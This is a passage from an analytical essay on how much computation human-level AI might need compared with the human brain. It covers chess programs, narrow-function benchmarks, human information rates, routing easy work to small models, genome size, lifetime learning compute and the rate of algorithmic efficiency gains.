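A larger saving might come from redesigning the remaining parts of the brain to suit the work. Byrnes thinks this is possible because humans have evolved very little since inventing science, so the brain's layout is presumably not the best one for doing it. He calls the size of the saving uncertain, gives no number, and has limited sympathy for people who expect it to be dramatic. When somebody proposes a different structure for intelligence, he usually thinks that the brain already works that way or that the brain's way is better.

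Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Byrnes quotes, thinks a superintelligence could probably run a mind equivalent to a human's on a 286, a computer chip from 1982. He thinks human engineers might eventually manage it on a home computer from 1995, after a hundred years or perhaps a thousand. Byrnes knows of no written argument for this. One objection is that processing live video takes at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame, which is more than a 286 can do, though a bookkeeping program would not need video. Byrnes's own objection, which is harder to avoid, is that a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory. He suspects the world is too complicated for anyone to do human work with so little stored knowledge.

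### Chess, insects and crows

In 2018, Christiano made the best-known case that human-level performance on some tasks may need much less computing power than a human brain. He said that a computation designed for chess can play much better than a person while using "a brain very much smaller than an insect brain", although people once thought that games such as chess and Go drew on the whole of human intelligence, and it still feels that way to the players. He argued that people evolved to be good at handling objects, planning movements and reasoning about one another, and that they use these abilities to play chess. This makes them much better than somebody mechanically following a chess procedure with pencil and paper, but it uses most of the brain's processing inefficiently.

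Christiano then suggested that science and engineering may be partly like this. He said a mind no more intelligent than a crow, but designed for science, might outdo people at it "pretty badly". On his rough scale, brain size grows by a factor of ten at each step from rats to crows to primates to humans, so a crow's brain is about a hundredth the size of a human's. With our reference figure for the human brain, that is 10^13 FLOP/s. He thought a brain a tenth the size of a human's would probably be enough to speed up technological progress enormously, and that one a hundredth or a thousandth the size might be enough.

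Byrnes checked the insect claim and found it plausible. A network that plays superhuman chess in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero has, he believes, fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has perhaps a million neurons and a billion synapses. But parameters and synapses measure how much a system can store, and the claim is about computation. A network of this type applies the same parameters to each of the 64 squares, with a multiplication and an addition each time, so a single look at a position takes up to:

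5 × 10^7 parameters × 64 squares × 2 = 6.4 × 10^9 FLOP

If a bee's synapses take as much computing power to reproduce as Carlsmith assumes for a human's, reproducing the bee's brain would take between 10^8 and 10^11 FLOP/s. With that much computing power, the network could examine between one position a minute and about 15 a second. Whether that would beat a grandmaster depends on how far ahead the program has to search, so Byrnes's check doesn't settle the claim about insects. This hardly matters for the human ceiling, because a program that needed a thousand times the highest estimate for the bee would still use only a tenth of the reference brain's computing power.

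The step from chess to science is much less secure. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), the computer scientist Boaz Barak describes an earlier version of the same inference. Early AI researchers wrongly assumed that a program able to become world chess champion would have to be generally intelligent. The roboticist Rodney Brooks's explanation was that they had taken intelligence to be whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging. On this account, the fact that chess needs little computing power shows that it was a poor test of intelligence, and is weak evidence about how much other tasks need. A chess program is also given the rules, the whole position and a test for winning, whereas a scientist often has to work out which question is worth asking.

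Christiano allowed for some of this. He said that science clearly makes better use of the brain than chess does, but that it was unclear how much better, and he placed science between chess and the tasks for which brains evolved. He offered the crow example as a conceivable case. His argument also fits with his earlier suggestion that the brain performs some tasks nearly as efficiently as possible. Those are probably old tasks such as seeing and moving, and a computer would need nearly as much computing power for them as the brain uses. It could need far less for accounting, which people have done for only a few thousand years.

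### Machines that do one thing a brain does

Existing programs give some direct evidence of how much computing power single functions need. Eric Drexler collected several examples in *Could 1 PFLOP/s systems exceed the basic functional capacity of the human brain?*, a chapter of a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. One PFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s, the same as our reference figure for the brain. In 2017 a machine of about that speed cost $150,000.

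Drexler applied the functional method described earlier to programs that came close to human quality at one narrow function. For each program, he estimated the share of the brain's current activity that the same function would take if neurons performed it. He excluded activity that only forms long-term memories, because machines learn separately from performing the function.

| Function | Computation at human pace | Share of 10^15 FLOP/s | Drexler's estimate of the brain's share |
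|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting pictures into 1,000 classes, ten a second | 10^10 FLOP/s | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Transcribing speech as it is spoken | 10^9 FLOP/s | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Translating one sentence a second | 10^11 FLOP/s | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

In each row, the brain's estimated share is 100 or 1,000 times the machine's. Drexler concluded that a machine performing 10^15 FLOP/s probably has at least ten times the raw capacity of a brain. These ratios imply that a whole brain is equivalent to only 10^12 to 10^13 FLOP/s, at or below the bottom of Carlsmith's range. But the same ratios would result if the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s and these programs are 100 to 1,000 times more efficient at their one function, or if the estimates of the brain's share are too high.

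As in Carlsmith's estimate from the visual cortex, the shares are the weak part of the method. Drexler acknowledges that no group of neurons does exactly what any of these programs does, but argues that the uncertainty is limited. The visual cortex is about a fifth of the brain, and much of its activity is extracting features from images, so he thinks it would be hard to defend giving that work a share above a tenth or below a thousandth.

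To estimate what a job needs, we can ignore his shares and look only at how much computing power the programs use. The most demanding of the three uses a ten-thousandth of the reference brain's computing power, or a hundredth if a brain is worth only 10^13 FLOP/s. Transcribing and translating a speech occupies a person's whole brain for the length of the speech, while the two programs together need about 10^11 FLOP/s.

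Byrnes's comparison of GPT-3 with the brain's language areas, mentioned earlier, covers more general thinking. He assumes that these areas make up a tenth of the cortex and that a thought takes about 0.3 seconds. With his figure of 10^14 FLOP/s for the cortex, a thought uses 3 × 10^12 FLOP. He estimates that one pass through GPT-3, including the extra work of learning from it, uses 3 × 10^11 FLOP, a tenth as much. The true advantage is probably smaller, because GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and a pass uses about 3 × 10^11 FLOP even without learning. Treating one pass, which produces a single token, as a thought also favors GPT-3.

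None of these programs does a whole job. Drexler describes the translation program as handling vocabulary, syntax and idiom without broader understanding. A professional translator who finds an ambiguous clause in a contract will work out which meaning the parties intended, or ask the client. Adding up the computing power needed for the narrow functions leaves out this work, which may be the part of the job that uses most of a brain.

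### Ten bits a second

People produce little information when they work, which is another kind of evidence that many jobs may need only part of a brain. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates the rate at about 10 bits a second across a wide range of activities. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Typing shows how the calculation works. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters a word, that is ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit:

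2 words a second × 5 characters a word × 1 bit a character = 10 bits a second

Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they have to type random letters. The calculation leaves out how hard they strike each key, because this force makes no difference to the text.

People seem to process information slowly even when they don't have to move their fingers. In blindfold speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and one record holder inspected it in 5.5 seconds, so he took in 11.8 bits a second before making a turn. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second, and the champion at memorising binary digits managed about 5. Zheng and Meister also list faster activities, including reading at 28 to 45 bits a second and recognising objects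 at 30 to 50, so the figure of about 10 bits a second is accurate to within a factor of five.

The senses take in far more information than behaviour expresses. The six million cone cells in an eye can each transmit about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion bits a second in total. Only about one bit in every hundred million reaches behaviour. Zheng and Meister can suggest why the parts of the brain that handle raw sensation and movement need so many neurons, but they say nobody has a plausible explanation for the large number in the parts that choose what to do. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, which is roughly the rate of behaviour as a whole.

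At 10^15 FLOP/s and 10 bits a second, the brain uses 10^14 FLOP for every bit of behaviour, or for every character the typist copies. This doesn't show that most of the brain is unnecessary for office work, because the amount of information in an answer doesn't tell us how much work it took to find. A chess player choosing among 32 legal moves conveys at most five bits. If she thinks for ten minutes, her rate is less than a hundredth of a bit a second, whether she is a beginner or a grandmaster. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains that the rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome a person removes each second. It puts no limit on the processing that goes into choosing the outcome.

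Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times in December 2024 that the estimated rate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he said, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. His objection is a good one if the estimate is meant to cover the whole nervous system. But a desk job can do without those signals, which supports the view that the brain's computing power is a loose ceiling on what such a job needs.

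Earlier experiments disagree about whether the rate is fixed. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) showed people stimuli that varied in uncertainty and duration. They estimated from the accuracy of the responses that people can control their own processing at only 3 to 4 bits a second. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) argued that the evidence for a constant rate came from studies of simple choices. They separated the information people use in tracking tasks into a predictable part, which they regard as needing almost no processing capacity, and a part that corrects for surprises. The second part grew as the task became harder.

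So the 10-bit figure supports only the conclusion that a program that receives and returns text can skip the enormous task of sifting what the eyes and ears take in. The program still has to choose the right text, and we don't know how much of the brain's processing goes into that.

### Average and peak

The finding that surprises take more processing than routine events has a parallel in most jobs, which can be easy most of the time and still require a person's full abilities for a few minutes. An insurance claims handler, for example, may go through dozens of ordinary claims in a day and then get one that makes sense only to someone who knows how builders hide damp.

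Suppose that 90% of the hours need 1% of a brain and the other 10% need all of it. The average requirement is:

(0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 100%) = 10.9% of a brain

At the reference figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, one hour of such work takes about 3.9 × 10^17 FLOP instead of 3.6 × 10^18, though at its peak it still requires the computing power of a whole brain.

Almost all of the average comes from the hard hours. If the easy work cost nothing at all, the average would fall only to 10%. What matters most is how rare the hard moments are:

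| Share of hours needing a whole brain | Average, if the rest need 1% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5% |
| 10% | 10.9% |
| 1% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% |

This helps explain why estimates of the saving in computing power differ so widely. Drexler's programs do the easy part of a job with a ten-thousandth of a brain's computing power. A whole job can need that little only if the hard part almost never comes up, or if somebody finds a way to do that part with very little computing power too. Christiano's crow is a proposal of the second kind, since it would lower the peak computing power a job needs.

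Someone who rents computation by the hour mostly pays for the average amount used, but a single machine that does the job at a person's speed has to be able to handle the peak. Byrnes's claim that a gaming PC is enough is therefore about the peak, which is the right measure for a system that can do science as well as John von Neumann did.

Sharing hardware brings the two closer together. If a hundred copies of the worker above have their hard moments independently, on average ten of them need a whole brain's computing power at any moment. A data centre with enough for twenty would meet the demand more than 99.9% of the time. Sharing helps much less when the hard moments arrive together, as they do for accountants in the weeks before a tax deadline and for insurers after a flood.

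A machine with less computing power can also handle the hardest parts of a job by taking longer over them. At a tenth of a brain's speed, it could do six minutes of hard thinking in an hour, provided its memory can hold the larger program. The delay may not matter for a letter or a tax return, but a program that drives a lorry or talks to an angry customer can't take that long.

### Sending the easy work to a small model

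A system can run on the average computing power its tasks need, rather than the peak, only if it can separate easy tasks from hard ones. Engineers call this routing. A model that needs little computing power handles the ordinary cases and passes the rest to one that needs more. Byrnes imagines robots in which a simple autopilot handles basic movements and "escalates" only the tricky decisions, so that one human-level system can run several robots at once.

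Drexler points to a form of routing within a single network. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component selects which parts of the network to use for each input and leaves the others idle. Noam Shazeer and colleagues found in 2017 that this could make a network's capacity 100 to 1,000 times larger with little extra computation. Drexler compares it to the way different tasks activate different regions of the brain. But the idle parts still have to be held in memory, so this routing saves computation without making the machine much smaller.

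Routing between separate models has a cost of its own, because the router makes mistakes. If every case takes equally long and the small model looks at all of them first, then:

average cost = cost of the small model + (share of cases sent on × cost of the large model)

If one case in ten is hard, and the small model passes on 90% of the hard cases and 5% of the easy ones, the large model receives 13.5% of the cases and the average computing power used is 14.5% of a brain's. But one case in every hundred is a hard one that stays with the small model, which can't handle it. If that is too many, the small model has to pass on more cases. Perhaps it can catch 99% of the hard cases only by also passing on 40% of the easy ones. Missed cases then fall to one in a thousand, and the average computing power rises to 47% of a brain's. If no misses are acceptable and the small model can't tell hard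 cases from easy ones, the large model has to process every case, so adding the small model saves no computing power.

Routing therefore works best where mistakes are easy to notice. If a small model writes code that fails its tests, the task can go to the larger model, so nobody has to predict which pieces of code will be hard. In bookkeeping, a ledger that doesn't balance is a similar signal. Routing also works where difficult cases are recognizable from the start, such as a letter in an unfamiliar language.

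Having a small model pass difficult cases to a larger one works badly when a difficult case looks ordinary. A false invoice from a supplier that doesn't exist may have the right layout, a plausible amount and a correct tax calculation. A clerk notices it because she remembers that the warehouse stopped buying the invoiced part in March. Noticing the problem takes nearly the same knowledge as solving it, so a model too small to solve it will probably not pass it on either. A doctor faces a similar difficulty when one of fifty patients with headaches has a tumour.

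Long tasks make the routine part harder as well. Barak pointed out in 2022 that a model with a 5% chance of error at each step may go off course in an exchange of more than 20 steps. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance of completing 20 steps without one is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% accuracy it is 82%. Barak expected this fivefold cut in errors to need more than five times the computation. In the example above, a fivefold increase in the computation for easy work, from 1% of a brain to 5%, raises the average from 10.9% to only 14.5%. Making routine work more reliable would therefore use up little of the saving in computation. Unrecognised hard cases are a more serious problem, because making the small model more accurate on ordinary cases may not help it notice the exceptions.

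## Whether human-made algorithms need more computation than evolved ones

Leaving out unused functions and sending easy cases to a small model would both bring the computation a job needs below what a brain uses, but a poor algorithm would raise it again. Natural selection has shaped nervous systems for roughly 600 million years, while people have written AI programs for about seventy. Human-made programs may therefore need far more computation than a brain to get the same result. The brain's computation would then still be an upper bound in principle, but not in practice.

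People have guessed both that human-made algorithms need less computation than evolved ones and that they need more. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives a reason for each guess: human designers can do better than blind chance, but many biological processes are still far beyond human technology.

### Two views of evolution

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes sorts these guesses into two schools. The first holds that programmers can easily improve on evolution, because it favors whatever helps animals reproduce in the short term and hardly selected anyone for writing code or inventing technology. The second holds that evolution filled the brain with finely tuned machinery. On this view, a newborn's brain resembles a learning program that has already been trained for millions of lifetimes, and programmers would have to write the results of that training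 into their source code.

Byrnes rejects most of the second view. He accepts that human intelligence depends on some tuning, for example of the brain's architecture (how its parts connect) and of what programmers call hyperparameters (the settings they choose before training). But he thinks a small team could find good enough values by trial and error.

Byrnes has little sympathy for the first view either, but he thinks algorithms could differ greatly in how well they suit the hardware that runs them. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), he estimates that silicon chips are about ten million times as fast as neurons. A fast processor with few parts can imitate a slow one with many parts by doing the steps one after another, but the slow one can't imitate the fast one. Some groups of neurons produce a steady rhythm by passing activity around a loop. Byrnes imagines a loop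 of 30 neurons and points out that a programmer could replace it with one line of code that calculates a sine wave.

Like the console emulators, this example is favourable because programmers already know the formula. Byrnes's case against the second school depends on the rest of the brain's algorithm being fairly short and on people being able to find it.

### Old skills and new ones

Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, which people find hard to do in their heads, but didn't match people at marking out each cat in a photograph, which people find easy, until the 2010s. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) uses this contrast to introduce the paradox that machines that reason formally are easy to build, while machines that see and move as well as people do are hard to build. Moravec explained that seeing and moving are harder to reproduce because evolution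 has had longer to improve them.

Erdil thinks a skill's age alone is not enough, and that the skill must also have made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Basic communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. An animal gains little from communicating well if the rest of its species communicates badly, so selection for communication stayed weak until human culture began to develop quickly. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, whereas mathematics and programming meet neither.

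This also explains why the pattern seems like a paradox. Strong selection for a skill leaves people similarly good at it, and we tend to call a skill easy if the best performers are not far ahead of everyone else. Erdil thinks genes could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another, whereas nobody's genes make their metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbour's. He suggests using the gap between typical and outstanding people with equal training as a rough sign of which skills AI will match first.

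On this basis, he predicted in December 2024 that AI would take over much of software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and science before it could do the work of plumbers, surgeons and car mechanics. He also put writing novels, composing music and parts of senior management in the early group.

That order has held so far. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The research organisation METR measures AI progress by how long tasks, mostly in software, take a person. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that AI could already do tasks that take seconds, was progressing through those that take hours and was close to those that take a full day. Plumbers and car mechanics have had no comparable competition from robots.

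But the order in which machines learn skills is weak evidence about how much computation the skills need. Erdil himself partly attributes the order to data. Programmers have published enormous amounts of code, while nobody has recorded plumbing on anything like that scale. A robot may also lag because its hands are clumsy.

Drexler's figures, described earlier, point the other way on computation. Seeing is as old and as strongly selected as any skill on Erdil's list, but the program that sorted pictures at a human pace needed only 10^10 FLOP/s. Translation, a very recent skill, needed ten times as much. Sorting pictures is only a small part of seeing, so the comparison doesn't refute Erdil, but it does suggest that an algorithm can take engineers decades to find and still need little computation to run. A skill's age may be a better guide to how long that search takes than to how much computation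 the finished program uses.

### How much a genome can hold

The second school also has to explain where evolution stored all its fine tuning. A child inherits genes, so anything evolution learned has to fit into the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four kinds and so holds two bits:

3 × 10^9 base pairs × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits a byte = 7.5 × 10^8 bytes

The human genome holds 750 megabytes, the figure Cotra (2020) uses in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Erdil puts it at 400 megabytes, but the difference hardly matters. If the brain has 10^14 synapses and the strength of each takes a byte to describe, listing them all takes 100 terabytes, over 100,000 times what the genome can hold. We also share a significant part of our DNA with plants, which have no nervous system.

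Erdil concludes that genes can't specify the strengths of the brain's connections, even in a highly compressed form. They can specify its architecture, its way of learning and some basic instincts, and the rest has to come from experience. He therefore thinks evolution was more like the work of engineers who decide how to build and train a neural network, and that it is a mistake to compare it with the training itself.

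This is a good argument against the strongest version of the second view, in which a newborn's synapses already hold the results of millions of lifetimes, but it doesn't rule out a weaker version. As source code with 40 characters a line, the genome's 750 megabytes would be nearly 19 million lines. Only some of the genome concerns the brain, but even 1% would be almost 190,000 lines. That would be a lot for Byrnes's small team to get right, though we don't know how many of those lines matter for intelligence.

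A short program can also be very hard to find. A password of 20 random characters takes up only 20 bytes, but guessing it could take longer than the age of the universe. Cotra doubts, for a related reason, that researchers could quickly design something as compact as a genome. Typical neural networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter for each input. A network with only 750 million parameters that used as much compute as a brain would have to perform millions of FLOP per parameter. Such networks would have taken much less compute to train, so she takes researchers' failure to build them as a sign that they didn't know how.

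### A lifetime of learning

If most of what an adult knows comes from experience, we can compare how much computation people and machines use to learn. Erdil takes 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain, a slightly narrower range than Carlsmith's, and multiplies it by the billion or so seconds that a person lives before the age of 30:

low: 10^14 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^23 FLOP

high: 10^16 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^25 FLOP

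The largest published estimate for training an AI system is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 to 5,000 times as much. AI systems also train on more data than people do. Cotra calculates that a person reading at normal speed would need about 100 lifetimes to read the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3. AlphaStar, which plays the computer game *StarCraft*, had 10,000 lifetimes of experience.

Erdil assumes that a system's performance depends on computation, data and algorithms. When he wrote, the leading AI systems had at least as much computation as a brain and much more data, yet people still outperformed them at many tasks. He concluded that the brain must have important algorithmic advantages, because otherwise those systems would already have been superhuman. But the brain does not have the better algorithm for every task, since a language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then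 answer complex questions about them.

Some of the extra training compute goes toward learning about a wider range of subjects. Byrnes guesses that GPT-3 holds 100 times as much information about vocabulary, celebrity gossip, insects and so on as any person does. A program that knew only one accountant's trade might not need all that training. The comparison also counts only one brain that learned successfully, and leaves out the people who trained and fell short. A country trains thousands of promising children to produce a world champion at Go, and most of them never get close.

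Even so, the gap is good evidence that people learn more efficiently than current machines, especially from small amounts of data. It's much weaker evidence about running costs, as GPT-3 shows. Reading three tokens a second, roughly a person's pace, it uses about 10^12 FLOP/s, a thousandth of our reference figure for the brain. Learning from a token takes about three times as much computation as just reading it. The totals for learning are therefore:

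GPT-3: 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 10^11 seconds of reading = 3 × 10^23 FLOP

a person: 10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds of life = 10^24 FLOP

Running GPT-3 took a thousandth of the computation of running a brain, but training it took about a third of the computation a brain uses to learn, mostly because GPT-3 needed a hundred times as much experience. Doubling the training text would double the computation needed for training without changing the computation needed to run the model. These figures show that a machine can need far more experience than a brain to learn without needing more computation to use what it has learned. They don't show how much computation a human-level system needs, because GPT-3 was well short of human level.

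If a job requires learning while doing it, a machine needs computation for learning as well as for performing the task. A new employee spends her first months finding out how the firm works, and Byrnes considers this kind of continuous learning essential for human-level AI. Suppose learning takes up 1% of a brain's processing on the job, and a machine needs a thousand times as much computation as the brain for learning but the same amount for everything else. The machine would then need about eleven brains' worth of computation, including ten for learning. A system that can look up the firm's documents instead of learning them would avoid most of this extra computation.

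### Cotra's allowance for worse designs

Cotra tried to quantify the inefficiency of human designs while estimating when people could afford to train transformative AI, which she describes as raising the growth of the world economy from about 3% a year to about 30%. She estimated the brain's computation at 10^15 FLOP/s and centred her estimate for running such a system at 10^16 FLOP/s, because the network architectures of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain. Her distribution is wide enough to include systems that need less computation than a brain.

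She made a much larger adjustment for learning. If the right starting point is the computation a brain does in its first 32 years, and that is 10^24 FLOP, she thought training a machine would take about a thousand times as much, or 10^27 FLOP. One reason was the amount of data that existing systems needed. Another was that larger networks need more data as well as more computation for each piece of it, so a system that takes ten times as much computation to run takes about a hundred times as much to train. She also thought babies might be born with some idea of faces, objects or the structure of language, which a machine would have to acquire in some other way.

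She also used a comparison between technology and nature that Christiano had looked into briefly. Human-made devices typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts, and 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Cotra thought running a brain was somewhat like running a device, and raising a brain from birth was somewhat like manufacturing a device.

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes objects that applying a general rule that human devices are 1,000 times worse than natural ones counts the same inefficiency twice. He calculates that a computer performing 10^15 FLOP/s at 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule would draw about 200 kilowatts, which is already 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Applying the rule as well would give 200 megawatts, which makes no sense because the 200-kilowatt figure already includes the inefficiency of the chips.

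The double-counting objection is correct about hardware. Once the brain's computation is measured in FLOP, the estimate is of how much computation a computer must do, regardless of how much electricity it uses. But a program can also waste FLOP, and Carlsmith's conversion doesn't include that waste. If a program takes ten steps where the brain's algorithm would take one, Cotra's tenfold allowance is correct and counts nothing twice.

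Byrnes assumes that researchers will discover how the brain learns and write that algorithm directly for a chip, instead of simulating neurons. He expects the right factor to be well below 1, at least once people have been using the algorithm for a few years. Cotra largely set aside the possibility of such a breakthrough. They therefore disagree mostly about whether anyone will find the brain's algorithm, and much less about how efficiently it would run on a chip.

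### Rerunning evolution

Suppose nobody ever understands the brain's algorithm. Researchers could still, in theory, find one as good by repeating the process that produced it. Cotra estimated what this would cost as an upper figure for training. Neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds. For most of that time, she reasoned, the typical animal was something like a nematode worm, with a nervous system worth about 10^4 FLOP/s, and about 10^21 such animals were alive at once. The total is:

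10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

This is 200 trillion times the largest published training estimate. She thought it very likely that this approach, or one that needed less computation, would work with 2020 methods, but gave about a 10% chance that even more would be needed.

One objection is that she counted only the neurons. Animals evolved by dealing with weather, food and each other, so a simulation would have to calculate all of that too, or the neurons would have nothing to respond to. If the environment took much more computation than the animals, 10^41 would be far too low as an upper estimate.

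How far the estimate is too low depends on how detailed the simulated environment must be. If the environment took as much computation as the neurons, the total would only double, to 2 × 10^41 FLOP. The environment's share would be 10^25 FLOP/s for the whole planet, or about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre of its surface. At that rate, one RTX 4090, the gaming card in Byrnes's example, could simulate about 4,000 square metres. This might be plenty for a world that looks like a good video game, and Cotra generally expects environments to need less computation than the agents in them.

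At the other extreme, *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* proposes counting every atom in living things and their surroundings, because natural selection acts on whole organisms rather than on neurons alone. Assuming one calculation per atom per second, the essay estimates 10^70 FLOP, but its own inputs give 10^60. It assumes 10^28 atoms for each of 10^10 people and multiplies by 10^6 to include everything else, which makes 10^44 atoms, over 10^16 seconds of evolution. Either figure would make the experiment impossible. But much of the computation in an atom-by-atom simulation would make no difference to which animals survived, just as much of the computation in a transistor-by-transistor emulator makes no difference to the game it runs.

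The objection shows that 10^41 isn't a safe upper limit on the computation needed to find an algorithm, but it doesn't affect the computation needed to run one. The brain runs on about 10^15 FLOP/s, however much computation evolution used to find it. Likewise, a program found by such a simulation wouldn't need more computation to run just because the search took a lot.

### How long an excess would last

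Even if the first human-level systems need far more computation than a brain, engineers will probably improve them. The time this takes depends on how quickly algorithmic efficiency rises. If the computation needed for a given result falls by the same factor every year, then:

years until the excess is gone = log(excess) ÷ log(yearly factor)

Estimates of how much better algorithms improve training efficiency each year vary a lot. Cotra assumed that they would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year. She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who took image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 and retrained each until it matched AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The best network of 2019 needed 1/44 as much training compute as AlexNet, so the compute required had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than this because researchers can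 improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on a broad goal.

Cotra underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. Astral Codex Ten cites Epoch AI data that put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, and gives this as the main reason her forecast for human-level AI, centred on the 2050s, now looks too late. Later research found that the measured rate can differ by a factor of ten depending on the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements, while the most advanced systems still had more room to improve.

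In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that had never been tested on the same ones. Their estimates of the gain in algorithmic efficiency were higher than those of earlier work, though broadly consistent with them.

The table uses these rates, along with a faster one of 6 times a year, to work out how long an excess would last.

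| Yearly improvement | Basis | Tenfold excess | Thousandfold excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Cotra's assumption | 8.8 years | 26 years |
| 1.7 times | Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 4.4 years | 13 years |
| 3 times | Epoch AI, leading AI systems | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | A faster rate, for comparison | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |

At the two faster rates, a thousandfold excess disappears within about six years. But the figures from Cotra, Hernandez and Brown, and Epoch AI all measure the computation needed to train a system, and the computation needed to run one may fall more slowly. By Cotra's rule, cutting running computation by a factor of 10 cuts training computation by a factor of about 100. If all progress took this form and training became 3 times as efficient each year, running computation would fall each year by a factor of only the square root of 3, or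 about 1.7. A thousandfold excess in running computation would then last about 12.6 years, or 7.7 years if training became 6 times as efficient each year.

Developers can change this balance. A smaller network trained on more data needs less computation to run, and Cannell says in his exchange with Byrnes that language models have moved in this direction. But from about 2024 it became common to get better answers by letting models do more computation on each question, which increases the computation used per task even if the model itself is more efficient. We therefore can't use a yearly rate for training to predict when a particular job will need no more computation than a brain.

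The calculation also assumes that algorithms never stop improving. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, Cotra assumed that better algorithms could eventually reduce the 2020 training requirement to no lower than a tenth if the right starting point was a human lifetime, and no lower than a hundred-thousandth if it was evolution. With a limit of a tenth, a thousandfold excess would shrink to a hundredfold one and stay there. These limits are guesses too, but a steady rate over five years doesn't guarantee the same rate for the next ten.

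Given these rates, the Metaculus forecast of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after the first demonstration looks strange. Byrnes considers it too high by at least three and a half orders of magnitude. If the computation needed to run such a system fell by a factor of between 1.7 and 3 each year, the first system, five years earlier, would have needed between 5 × 10^18 and 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That is between about 1,200 and 18,000 H100 chips at top speed to do the work of one person. Some forecasters may have expected that. Byrnes speculates that others saw that the systems of the day were not yet at human level and concluded that they needed to be much bigger, without allowing for any important improvement in algorithms.

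### A principle nobody has found

Byrnes's own estimate could also be wrong, and he lists ways a gaming PC might turn out to be at least a thousand times too weak. He thinks the most likely is that the brain uses an important principle of intelligence that is not strictly necessary but cuts the computation by many orders of magnitude. Researchers would miss it, reach human level by building much bigger systems instead, and still not have discovered it a few years later.

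The fast Fourier transform is a good example of such a principle. A Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into its component frequencies. For a million measurements, the obvious method takes about a trillion multiplications. The fast method gives the same answer with about 20 million, which is 50,000 times fewer. Someone who didn't know about it could still do the job with enough hardware, and might not realize that so much of the work was unnecessary. Carl Friedrich Gauss had worked out the fast method by about 1805, but it became widely known only after James Cooley and John Tukey published their version in 1965.

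Byrnes is less worried about a second possibility, that researchers will find an algorithm of which only a small part is needed. Something like this happened with attention, a method for weighting the parts of a network's input by their relevance to each step. Researchers combined it with many other components until a 2017 paper showed that most of them were unnecessary. Byrnes expects that once an algorithm of this kind has been widely known for three years, somebody will have found the necessary part and removed the rest. The first case is harder because simplifying a program can't reveal a principle that the program doesn't contain.

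The three years Byrnes allows are too short at the measured rates of improvement. A system that starts out needing a thousand times as much computing power as the brain would still need about 37 times as much after three years if its efficiency tripled each year, and nearly 5 times as much if its efficiency rose sixfold each year. To come within the brain's budget in that time, it would need either a smaller excess at the start or a discovery beyond steady engineering.

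Progress since 2020 isn't evidence that such a discovery is coming. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI has improved mostly through more computation and gradual efficiency gains, and by 2026 no new approach had replaced the old one, although Yudkowsky had argued that one might. This makes it more likely that researchers can reach human level without knowing everything the brain does, which is the first half of Byrnes's worry.

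The brain's ability to learn from little data is the best candidate for what human-made algorithms are missing. Byrnes thinks people's main advantage over AI is in figuring out tasks they don't yet know how to do. If the missing principle concerns only learning, a machine without it will need a lot of computation for training but may still need little for familiar work. It would need more for new work, because it would have to try many approaches where a person might need only a few.

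## Problems whose search cost grows exponentially

Trying many approaches can quickly require too much computation, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each step offers b choices, there are b^d possible plans of d steps. With ten choices at each step, there are 10,000 four-step plans and a million six-step plans.

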